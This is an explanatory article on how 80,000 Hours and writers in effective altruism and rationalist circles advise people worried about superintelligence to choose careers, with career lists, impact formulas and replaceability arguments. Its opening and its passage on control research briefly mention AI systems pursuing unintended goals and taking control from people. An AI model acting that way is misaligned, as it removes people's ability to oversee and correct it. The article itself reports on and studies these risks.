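# How people worried about superintelligence are advised to choose a career

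## Who advises people worried about superintelligence, and which careers do they compare?

Several organisations and a larger number of individual writers give career advice to people who think that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The advice developed from about 2010 in two overlapping communities, the effective altruism movement and the rationalist community. Its most prominent source today is 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. These advisers mostly assume the danger is real and debate whether a worried person should do research, enter government, campaign, fund other people's work or join a company that builds the technology.

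80,000 Hours (2026) thinks that AI systems able to do the most valuable intellectual work, from scientific research to running businesses, will probably exist by 2040 and perhaps much sooner. Such systems could pursue goals that nobody intended and take control away from people in the process. They could also help a small group seize power or help someone design a weapon. If AI systems come to do the research that produces their successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, there may be little time to correct mistakes. The advisers care most about preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

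People can take the risk from superintelligence seriously without expecting a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, who heads the advanced AI safety team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophic goals by default. But he said he works on the problem because he finds that outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of effort.

80,000 Hours aims its advice at English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to thinking impartially about where they could do most good. Its staff believe that a few people account for much of what gets done in the most important fields, that younger people change course more readily, and that older people can often contribute sooner. They also count the language models these readers consult as part of their audience.

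### Two communities that treat a career as a moral choice

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. It focuses on careers because work takes up a huge share of a person's time and jobs differ enormously in how much good they do. Ordinary careers advice rarely compares jobs on that basis, so a well-meaning person can easily do only a small fraction of the good they might have done. 80,000 Hours gives roughly this argument as its reason for existing. It adds that welfare counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs, which makes extinction from superintelligence especially bad because it would prevent every later generation from existing. Someone can fear extinction without that premise, since it would kill everyone now alive, but the premise is much of the reason for ranking AI above problems such as malaria.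 The organisation also tells readers to respect common-sense moral limits and not to pursue the greatest total welfare by any means.

The rationalist community is centered on LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for discussing how to think more accurately. Many of its members took up AI risk early, largely because Yudkowsky had. Someone in the community who says that AI may well kill everyone, but plans a career over the next thirty years as though it won't, can expect others to point out the inconsistency. Effective altruists put the same pressure on both individuals and institutions. When 80,000 Hours changed course in 2025, it credited effective altruists with pushing it to ask whether its plans fitted its beliefs about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

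### The advisers

80,000 Hours is a mid-sized charity with a large readership. According to its own review, in 2024 it had about 37 staff and contractors, spent about $10 million, held about 1,300 advising calls and listed about 5,500 vacancies on its job board. Its cofounder Benjamin Todd published a book-length version of the advice in 2026. The organisation considers itself part of effective altruism but seeks a much wider audience than the movement has.

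Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it took its present name in 2013. For most of its history it did mathematical research on how to make a superintelligent system safe. Since 2024 it has put most of its effort into persuading the public and governments that nobody should build one. It has influenced career advice more through its view of what needs doing than through job listings. MIRI's head was among the people 80,000 Hours interviewed for *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines* (2015).

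That review also suggests how narrow the choice was then, since it covered only research careers (technical research, forecasting and "strategic research"). It warned that the wider academic world did not yet respect the subject.

Advice also comes from people who post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom work for the organisations whose vacancies they describe. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, which appeared on both forums, makes a typical plea. It says that the world is in an emergency and that, while not everyone should drop what they are doing, "a lot of people should". The post argues for more recruitment and training and comes from a team that funds both, which is a reason to read it with some care, though the team did collect data. In its 2023 survey, respondents listed the four strongest influences on their career path without prompting. A quarter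 named university groups and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

Training programmes also give advice, at least indirectly, because people apply for the places that exist. MATS trains new safety researchers, and BlueDot Impact has reached more than 7,000 people with its introductory courses. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) runs a fellowship for people who want to work in policy, and Tarbell trains journalists. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, two organisations in the field estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 of any other kind.

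### The turn to advanced AI in 2025

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it continued to advise people about many other causes. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Many expect AGI to come shortly before superintelligence.

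80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons for the shift. AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around it, so people who moved quickly could still influence them. The organisation also thought it could help more people to do so. It would now do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, though its old articles would stay online and its job board would still list other roles that met a higher bar. Staff pointed readers with other priorities to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, and said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

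In the announcement, 80,000 Hours originally called AGI by 2030 plausible, and it kept that wording through January 2026. It then changed the timeframe to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than even odds.

Not all readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change. One commenter thought the new direction was valuable but wanted it under a separate name, because no small newcomer could replace a general careers service that had spent thirteen years improving and earning trust. The commenter added that if transformative AI really was five years away, the world would need nuclear and pandemic specialists at their best now, whatever they thought about AI. A staff member replied that they had considered a separate site and might still build one, but that the existing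 site failed to convey the urgency they felt.

80,000 Hours describes the change as fairly small at the highest level, since AI was already at the top of its ranking. That seems right for readers who are already convinced about AI, but those still choosing between AI and factory farming lose more, because the best-known source of comparisons between the two has more or less stopped working on factory farming.

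### The careers on the list

80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* has 24 entries in its 2026 version. Some are close neighbours and share a row here.

| Path | What the person does all day |
|---|---|
| AI safety technical research | Runs experiments on current models to find and fix dangerous behaviour, or works out mathematically what a safe system would look like |
| AI policy and strategy research | Studies which laws, standards and agreements would reduce the danger, and writes proposals |
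| AI policy in the US government; congressional staffing | Briefs officials and lawmakers, drafts bills and rules, negotiates with other offices |
| Technical governance | Turns technical knowledge into things regulators can use, such as ways of checking that a developer keeps to an agreement |
| AI security | Attacks systems to find their weak points, protects trained models from thieves, builds barriers against AI systems that misbehave |
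| AI hardware | Advises on the chips that AI needs, including how to track them |
| China-related safety and governance | Helps Chinese developers and officials make AI safe |
| AI safety advocacy | Meets lawmakers, builds coalitions, organises volunteers, talks to the press |
| Grantmaking | Looks for promising projects, checks the plans and the people, decides who gets money |
| AI safety field-building | Teaches courses, finds mentors for newcomers, plans events, manages researchers |
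| Macrostrategy research | Writes about large open questions, such as which dangers will matter most in the coming decades |
| Earning to give | Does a well-paid job, in quantitative trading for instance, and donates a large part of the income |
| US electoral politics | Works on election campaigns, or runs for office |
| Diplomacy | Negotiates with other states |
| Forecasting | Makes predictions and helps institutions to use them |
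| Journalism; public thought leadership | Reports on important problems, or builds a personal audience for ideas about them |
| Founding organisations; scaling them; research management | Starts the groups in which others do the work, or hires for them and keeps them running |
| Pandemic prevention; nuclear security | Works on defences against engineered viruses, or on policy to make nuclear war less likely |
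| Effective altruism field-building | Recruits and supports people for the movement as a whole |

One-line descriptions of these jobs leave out much of the daily work. Technical research can involve regular contact with colleagues. Scott Emmons, a researcher interviewed for *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, starts his day by reading papers, then meets collaborators, answers email, attends his lab's weekly meeting and codes for a few hours. Grantmakers spend much of their time looking for people to fund, and a single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Work in Congress varies by office. In 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a lawmaker's personal staff handle constituents' problems and scheduling as well as policy, while committee staff write more of the legislation. Advocates rely on their contacts. "I'd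 rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages," one expert told the interviewers for 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*.

Six entries on the list are labelled "key bottleneck": AI safety field-building, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. Technical research, which was near the centre of the 2015 advice, is not. An earlier version of the list ranked it second, behind AI governance (work on the laws, policies, standards and agreements that constrain AI development).

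80,000 Hours gives differing accounts of how easily a newcomer can get one of these jobs. *The case for prioritising AI risks* (2025) says that a person can often find a job after about 100 hours of reading and talking to people. *AI safety technical research* warns that technical research roles can be very hard to get and that preparing for them may take years. Applicants are also unevenly spread across jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while the institute heard from only a few qualified people for a post helping to run the fellowship. The 100-hour figure may well hold for an experienced manager or a security engineer, whose skills the field lacks, but it is a poor guide for a graduate who wants to do research.

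### Capabilities research and safety research

The 2026 list has no separate entry for jobs at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. The earlier list had one, with a warning about "a substantial risk of doing harm". Jobs at these companies now come under other entries, mainly technical research and security. Whether people do good there depends heavily on which of two kinds of work they end up advancing.

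Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks such as writing code, planning or doing science. Safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It includes interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms why a model does what it does, and control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if its goals are bad. Safety research has always been much smaller. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020, while developers spent billions on making AI more capable. The number of people working on the risks has since grown, from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025 by one count and to "a few thousand" by another, presumably because the counts include different people.

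A single piece of work can belong to both categories. In training from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of the sort they preferred. 80,000 Hours lists attempts to extend this method to stronger systems among the promising approaches to safety. But the same method helped turn erratic text generators into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use, which brought in money for building stronger systems. The overlap is hard to avoid because a safety technique that makes a model much less useful will lose out to less safe rivals. 80,000 Hours says that any practical solution has to keep the system competitive.

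80,000 Hours suggests that many people who want to find out whether they are suited to safety research would do best to get an ordinary machine-learning engineering job outside safety. Someone who follows that advice may spend a year or two making AI more powerful in order to learn how to make it safe, and has to judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk. Researchers disagree sharply about such judgements. Some think that particular safety strategies raise the risk of catastrophe. Others think the whole field has done more harm than good so far. One argument 80,000 Hours reports is that the field sped up AI development by drawing attention to its economic potential.

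## Which criteria are used to rank careers?

Career advisers in this field mostly rank jobs by multiplying. A person estimates how pressing a problem is, how effective a particular job is against it and how well they themselves would do that job, then takes the product. 80,000 Hours' *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?* gives the formula:

Expected impact = pressingness of problem × effectiveness of opportunity × personal fit

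"Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Pressingness is how much good a typical unit of work or money does on the problem. Effectiveness is how much better the chosen approach is than a typical one, multiplied by the resources that someone in the role usually directs. Personal fit is how much a person contributes relative to the average in that line of work.

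### Choosing the problem

80,000 Hours splits pressingness into scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how much progress extra work would buy) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). These multiply as well, because their units cancel:

Good done per extra person = good done per 1% of the problem solved × % of the problem solved per 1% more resources × % more resources per extra person

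The three criteria are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Advisers favor small fields because one more person adds 1% to a field of a hundred but only 0.01% to a field of ten thousand. They often score each criterion so that two extra points mean ten times as much, which makes adding the scores equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes how this reasoning led him from global health to AI. The world's poorest people are about twenty times poorer than the poor of rich countries, so resources should go about twenty times as far among them. Picking the best health treatments might multiply that by five, for a hundredfold gain. He then turned to future generations. If humanity lasted another 100 million years, at one generation per century, a million generations would follow, a multiplier so large that ordinary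 doubts about tractability make little difference. A war that killed everyone would be far worse than a war that killed 99% of people and let civilisation recover, although for people now alive the difference is about 1%. Todd then looked for neglected threats to civilisation, considering climate change, which gets $6–10 billion a year from philanthropy, and pandemic prevention, which gets about $1 billion, before settling on AI.

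AI also scores worse on neglectedness than it used to. A few thousand people now work in the field, up from about 300 in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*. By the arithmetic above, a field ten times larger makes each newcomer's contribution worth about a tenth as much, unless the problem has become more urgent or easier to work on. People disagree about how tractable the problem is. Most AI researchers in a 2023 survey called alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, harder than other problems in AI. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic and adds that even a low chance of success could justify the work because so much is at stake.

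Someone who has already decided to work on AI can mostly ignore how pressing a problem is, since that is the same for all their options. It matters again when they choose which danger of AI to work on. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list.

### Can a career be neutral towards AI?

Longtermism is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. One argument on the Effective Altruism Forum is that nearly every longtermist should work on AI, because superintelligence will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad, and will affect both whether humanity survives and how fast everything people value grows afterwards. The argument relies on an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that AI is about three times as likely as biological threats to cause extinction.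 On this view, even Ord's estimate overstates the biological risk, because perhaps a thousand survivors would be enough to keep the species going, so most longtermists with a biology background should switch to AI too. The work considered useful includes coaching, interface design and fiction.

Several commenters thought this went too far. One pointed out that preventing a nuclear war also raises the chance that anyone is around to build AI, and that a person very well suited to nuclear policy might do more good there. The multiplication supports the point about fit, because if AI is three times as pressing as pandemics, someone who would be four times as good at biosecurity as at AI work would do more good by staying in biosecurity.

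Another commenter argued that a collapse could matter even if it didn't kill everyone. If it cut humanity's chance of a flourishing future to 90%, it would be about a tenth as bad as extinction, which matters a good deal if collapses are much more likely than extinctions. A further objection was that the argument's way of comparing risks requires doubters to explain, step by step and with probabilities, how a virus could kill everyone. Biosecurity specialists can't safely publish such explanations, and complicated risks are hard to lay out so neatly.

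The premise that every career affects AI also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If it is true, some careers affect AI for the worse, and a longtermist who moves into the field only ensures a larger effect, which may be harmful.

### The approach and the leverage of the role

Approaches to the same problem also differ in value. 80,000 Hours' *Starter Guide* (2022) recommends a "hits-based" search, which means favouring approaches that could be among the very best even if they may well fail. In an invented example, a one-in-twenty chance of doing 200 units of good is worth 10 units on average, which is better than a certain 5. This reasoning often leads people towards research, policy change and movement-building. One practical drawback is that after five years without results, a person can't easily tell whether they chose badly or were unlucky.

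Leverage is the amount of money, attention and skill that a role lets someone direct at a problem. An advocate who brings two people into AI risk work has twice the leverage of one who brings in one, if the recruits are equally skilled. Officials, journalists and grantmakers have high leverage because they direct other people's resources. 80,000 Hours adds that leverage only counts relative to what would have happened without the person, so replaceability also matters. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the job about as well.

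### Personal fit and career capital

Advisers agree that fit matters a great deal but define it slightly differently. 80,000 Hours compares a person with the typical worker in the field. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Personal fit* compares them with the other candidates likely to take the job. The second test is much harder in a crowded field, where an applicant who would outperform most working researchers may be no better than the runner-up. The entry adds that people who can coordinate should also consider comparative advantage, meaning which of them would give up the least by taking a role.

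Career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position to have an impact later. 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* divides it into skills, connections, credentials and "runway", which is how long someone could live on savings. It advises at least six months of runway, and 12 to 18 for a major career change. Narrow career capital helps with one goal, while flexible career capital is useful in many roles and suits people who are unsure about the long run.

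That older framework adds together the role's impact, the career capital it builds and its working conditions, then multiplies the sum by fit. A junior job with little immediate impact can therefore score well if people learn a lot from it. The newer formula counts career capital as part of fit. In both, career capital is built for later use, and there will be less time to use it if forecasts of early superintelligence are right.

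### A worked example

Suppose a person is choosing between safety research and policy, using invented numbers. "Role value" is the pressingness of the problem times the effectiveness of the job, and an average worker has a fit of 1. Research has a role value of 10, but the person would be poor at it, with a fit of 0.3. Policy has a role value of 6, and the person would be good at it, with a fit of 1.5. Multiplying role value by fit gives 3 for research and 9 for policy, so policy ranks higher.

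If training raises the person's fit for research to 1.5, research scores 15 and the other option scores 9. The two would tie at a fit of 0.9, so research becomes the better choice once the person is a nearly average researcher.

Adding the numbers would have put research ahead from the start, by 10.3 to 7.5, because the job's importance would have made up for doing it badly. When the numbers are multiplied, a factor near zero keeps the product small even if the others are large. With a fit of 0.05, even a research role three times as valuable would be worth only 1.5. For this reason, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* says it would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it. Raising the weakest factor is also often the easiest way to increase the product, because a fit of 0.3 has more room to triple than a fit of 1.5.

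Multiplying the factors also multiplies the errors in them. Someone who rates each of three factors three times too high will rate their product 27 times too high. 80,000 Hours describes the factors as rough rules of thumb that partially overlap, so a person can also count one advantage twice, for instance by treating a promising line of research as evidence both that the problem is tractable and that the approach is effective.

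### Do people differ as much as the advisers claim?

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* says that fit is often the most important factor once someone has found a few promising paths. Its main argument is that a few people in each field produce most of the output. In the leading study that 80,000 Hours cites, the top tenth of contributors made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%, so an average member of the top tenth contributed about 17 times as much as an average member of the bottom half. A study of Norwegian universities found that the less productive half contributed a similar share.

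This large gap is in output, measured mostly by publications and similar contributions. Some of it is due to luck, since two equally able researchers can choose equally promising questions and find that one is much easier to answer. Some is due to the workplace. Star investment analysts, for example, drop in the rankings when they move to another firm. A career-changer needs to know how much people differ in ways they can detect beforehand, and the evidence for that is weaker.

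80,000 Hours cites a review of a century of research on hiring tests. The best method, the structured interview, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Unstructured interviews, the method in the data closest to relying on gut feeling, had a correlation of 0.19, and years of experience had one of 0.07.

In the worked example, if a person's estimates of their own fit are about as accurate as the best hiring tests, a crude correction would keep only 40% of each estimate's distance from the average of 1. Their estimated fit would rise from 0.3 to 0.72 for research and fall from 1.5 to 1.2 for policy. This correction alone would turn policy's threefold lead into a tie, with both options scoring 7.2.

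People seem to differ greatly in how well they do complex work such as research, but someone who hasn't yet tried the work knows little about how they would compare with others. 80,000 Hours reaches much the same conclusion and recommends starting with small tests and moving to larger ones: a few hours of reading, conversations with people in the field, a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree.

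### Aptitudes before paths

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, suggests that people, especially early in their careers, first consider fit, meaning what kind of work they could become very good at, and decide later which cause to use it for. Fit is easier to judge than impact, because people get feedback on whether they are good at selling or coding and almost none on whether they have made extinction less likely. It is also easier to change causes than skills in mid-career, since a great salesperson can easily join an organisation that works on a different problem but will struggle to become a great engineer.

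Whether people consider the problem or their aptitudes first matters because they learn the value of each at different speeds. If they knew the true values, the product would be the same in either order. Karnofsky's advice to start with aptitudes is strongest for a 20-year-old with no track record. It is weaker for someone who could do several jobs well, and some effective altruists prefer to shortlist high-impact careers first and then ask about fit, since otherwise people tend to end up in whatever they already enjoy. 80,000 Hours' *Advanced series* takes a middle course, advising people to build skills early but to choose ones that bring leverage.

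Karnofsky has also matched jobs that could reduce the risks from AI to the people they suit:

| Job | Who it suits |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering on AI safety | People with technical ability, though not necessarily a background in AI |
| Information security, to keep powerful AI systems from thieves | Security experts, or people willing to start in junior roles, probably outside AI |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Generalists, with major advantages and drawbacks |
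| Government and the think tanks that advise it | Generalists who can wait, since impact probably takes a long time |
| Political campaigns and related work | Generalists with a clear view of which politicians deserve help |
| Forecasting | People with a strong record of accurate predictions; part-time work is possible |
| "Meta" work, which helps others to find useful jobs | Mostly generalists |
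| Projects with little guidance, such as drafting safety standards | People who read the description and think at once that it fits them |

Generalists can do the jobs in about half the table's rows. Karnofsky presented the table as a snapshot and expected it to change a lot from year to year. He disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest in the row on AI companies. He also told readers to work about as hard as they would at any other job, because people who devote themselves entirely to one goal tend to lose both their judgement and their health.

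### Putting a number on one career

Some people have tried to replace scores with an actual estimate of what one more safety worker achieves. In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a unit, the microdoom, equal to a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The estimate assumed that the risk from AI exceeded 20% and used three simple models:

| Model | Assumptions | Risk averted by one career |
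|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 350 people work on safety now; 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 microdooms |
| Unequal performance | The 350 have cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them did 90% of it | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |
| Straight line | Growth from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 points | 10 microdooms |

The contributor valued one microdoom at 8,000 lives, a millionth of the people now alive. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, which makes one microdoom worth about $40 million.

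In the diminishing-returns model, each newcomer adds less than the last, along a logarithmic curve. One more person reduces the risk by the total possible reduction divided by both the current workforce and the natural logarithm of the ideal workforce, 100,000. That gives 0.2 ÷ (350 × 11.5), or about 50 in a million (50 microdooms). The result depends heavily on the size of the field, so with 3,000 people, close to current estimates, it falls to 6 microdooms. The model also implies, oddly, that the first 350 people had already achieved half of what 100,000 could.

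The unequal-performance model gets its average by dividing a 10-percentage-point reduction in risk among 350 people, so the result depends entirely on the guess that safety work had already reduced risk by that much. It also assumes that a tenth of the people do 90% of the work, while the productivity studies found that they do half. And it estimates the average worker's contribution, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one extra worker adds, which is normally less. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, an older calculator, relies on users' guesses about the future size of the research community, and one user objected that people who start early are worth more than those who start later.

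*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) counts years of life instead, and its low and median cases show how far apart reasonable-looking inputs can lead:

- The low case starts with 83 billion years of life that a catastrophe in 30 years would destroy. Safety research has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, which saves 8.3 million years. Divided among 10,000 researchers, that is 830 years each.
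- The median case starts with 500 billion years and gives research a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%. That saves 12.5 billion years, or 5 million for each of 2,500 researchers.

The median result is about 6,000 times the low one. Different estimates of the amount of life at stake account for a factor of six, and different numbers of researchers account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 250 comes from different guesses about whether research works, and neither guess is based on measurement.

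*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tries to estimate a lower bound for such figures by using sceptical inputs throughout. It assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, that each doubling of all past research effort cuts that risk by 5%, and that about 90 billion present and future lives are at stake. A new graduate would contribute about 1.7 of the field's roughly 15,000 researcher-years before AGI arrives, and 30% of the graduate's contribution would be work nobody else would have done. The paper's calculator values this contribution as equivalent to donating $13.6 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. After a discount for the chance that AI overtakes the charities' work, matching the graduate's contribution would take donations of about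 $5.1 million a year. Simply multiplying the stated inputs gives about half the $13.6 million, which is a small discrepancy for estimates of this kind.

In May 2026, a member of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, reported a much bigger error. The student had attributed the 0.75% to the group, but its actual estimate was 25%. The student didn't know where the wrong figure had come from, but suspected they had failed to check it while using an AI model to find sources. Since the result is proportional to this input, the correction alone would multiply the result by 33. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

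### The Center for AI Safety's models of training programmes

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models that count the "quality-adjusted research years" a programme adds, but do not estimate extinction risk. One such year is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, a field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable when someone tries to fool them. The models adjust each participant's future work for job type, ability, relevance, productivity and the chance of leaving the field, then subtract the work the participant would have done without the programme.

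In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years, which is 1.16 research years on average, and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. The ten together yield 11.6 years, or 58 per million dollars. The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
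|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying one outstanding scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event ranks first because it costs about $15 a head and the modellers assumed that it very slightly influences many researchers' choice of topic for years afterwards. They also noted that such events don't scale well. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the field needs more of them.

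The results depend mostly on two judgements: how relevant a topic is, and how the value of research changes with time. Plausible views about a topic's relevance differ enough to change a programme's estimated value a thousandfold. In the models, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so one year of work now is worth as much as six years of work done eight years later. Someone who thinks later research is more valuable, because it can use more advanced AI systems, would get very different figures for programmes that train students.

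The models are useful for comparing ways of producing researchers. They can't be used to compare research with policy, because they assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. Even the ranking of researchers depends on a strong opinion, that one professor counts for as much as ten scientists or a hundred engineers.

In 2011 Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, made an objection that applies to all these estimates. When most inputs are guesses, an astonishing result is more likely to come from a mistake than from an astonishing opportunity, so people should adjust it heavily towards what they would have expected beforehand. He thought they rarely adjusted it enough. GiveWell found that its own estimates tended to look worse the longer it studied them, even though it works on health programmes that researchers can test, whereas nobody can run a trial on human extinction.

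### When the work might do harm

All the estimates above assume that safety work reduces the risk at least a little. Commenters on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thought this assumption was the biggest gap in the model. One agreed with critics that much past safety research did harm by speeding up AI development. Another wrote that the effect of any work on AI will outweigh everything else in a person's life, and that the hard part is making sure the effect is good.

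The student suggested handling this with a probability, such as a 90% chance that doubling effort cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The average is then an 8% reduction, only slightly less than 10%, but this result depends on the 90% figure, which nobody has measured either.

This number can change the ranking in the invented example. The trained researcher's fit is still 1.5, but the role's value is now either 10 or minus 10. If there is a 90% chance that research helps, it is worth 12 and still beats policy's 9. At 80% the two are equal. Research is worth 6 at 70%, nothing at 50%, and minus 3 at 40%. Informed people's estimates span that whole range. Policy work is subject to the same uncertainty, since a badly drafted law or a campaign that provokes a backlash can also make things worse.

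Doubt about whether work helps or harms damages a ranking more than doubt about how much it helps. Someone who overestimates a job's benefit may pick the second-best option and still do some good, but someone who mistakes a harmful job for a helpful one does more harm the more talent and leverage they have. Better estimates of fit or of the number of future people won't settle the order, because those figures only enlarge an effect that could be good or bad. 80,000 Hours suggests scoring risky options with a realistic best and worst case instead of a single figure. For much AI work, that range would run from well below zero to well above it, and the ranges for research and policy would overlap almost completely.

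The commenter who thinks past safety research did harm concluded that people should not start a career in AI safety unless they can explain how earlier safety work went wrong and how they would avoid the same mistakes. The commenter said that working this out matters more than adjusting the inputs to a model.

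## What if someone else would have taken the job?

If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have found someone else, and most of the same patients would have lived. 80,000 Hours used this example in its early years to explain counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. This difference is smaller when the person is easier to replace.

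Jeff Kaufman's *Replaceability* (2012) estimates that a surgeon performs about 4,000 life-saving operations over a career. If the surgeon quits at 47, other surgeons save the remaining 2,000 patients. A surgeon who saves 4,400 people when a replacement would have saved 4,000 makes a difference of 400 lives. If the surgeon saves only 3,600, then 400 more people die than if the replacement had taken the job.

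This reasoning favoured earning to give. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a graduate who could save ten lives a week at a charity. If her replacement would save nine, she adds only one. If she takes a high-paying job and donates two-thirds of her salary, nearly all of that money is additional, because the person she displaces would have given away very little.

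MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. Only a factor of two came from replaceability, since he assumed that half of the charity work would have happened anyway. Another factor of two came from earning enough to pay two charity workers, and a factor of ten came from choosing a better charity to fund.

### Why 80,000 Hours gave the argument less weight

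Some readers took the argument to mean that useful jobs were pointless. One had planned to save lives by researching infectious diseases. In *Everybody's replaceable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this reader recalls concluding that taking a research job would only displace an equally good applicant. The reader also recalls becoming deeply depressed while finishing a degree that no longer seemed useful.

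Todd apologised in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He feared that the organisation had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself. He still thought the surgeon argument was sound, but it only shows that people contribute less than they seem to, without showing how much less. Half of a large impact is still large. He gave three reasons to expect that a good deal remains:

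- If the first choice declines, the employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary.
- The first choice may be much better than the second.
- The person who would otherwise have taken the job can do something else useful.

The first reason depends on the employer. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, said that charities in the movement often had posts they had been trying to fill for some time. Donors were also holding money back, so a charity that found a good candidate could raise the extra salary. He called this "threshold hiring", in which everyone above a certain standard gets a job and so displaces nobody.

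In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), a conversation with his colleague Arden Koehler, Todd contrasted this with English barristers. Their number is more or less fixed and many people want the work, so an extra applicant adds almost nothing. Most jobs fall between these cases. When one more person is willing to do a job, pay falls slightly and employers hire slightly more people, so the workforce grows by a fraction of a person, which Todd guessed averages about a half. The extra person may also have less valuable work to do. The UK has around 100,000 doctors, who already treat the most urgent cases, so one more doctor will do less good than the average doctor.

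AI safety now has jobs of both kinds. The IAPS policy fellowship, which has thousands of applicants, is like the barristers' profession, while the hard-to-fill job of helping to run it is closer to threshold hiring. A worried graduate applying for the fellowship should therefore discount their contribution much more than an experienced manager who could help run it. Todd suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire the applicant.

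His second reason depends on how widely ability varies. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) points out that a long list of applicants does not by itself make the best one replaceable. If ability varies little, a large pool will contain several top candidates who are almost equally good. If a few people are far better than everyone else, the gap between first and second can stay wide, or even grow, as more people apply. Todd thought the second pattern was common in the organisations he knew, and that it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the next.

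An employer who believed that would be about as happy with the first choice working half-time as with the runner-up working full-time. That is hard to believe of two people who both passed several rounds of selection, especially since even the best hiring tests predict performance rather poorly. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*, an early post defending work in banking, also assumed the opposite about banks, saying that the choice between top candidates was probably "pretty random". Banks may differ from small charities in this respect, but people should be suspicious if they consider themselves irreplaceable in the jobs they want to take but not in the jobs they want to excuse.

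### The chain of displaced candidates

Todd developed the third reason in 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016). Suppose Amy and Bob apply for the same job and Amy would be slightly better at it. If Amy takes it, Bob will do other useful work. Simply comparing the two candidates leaves that work out, so it seems to matter little which of them takes the job.

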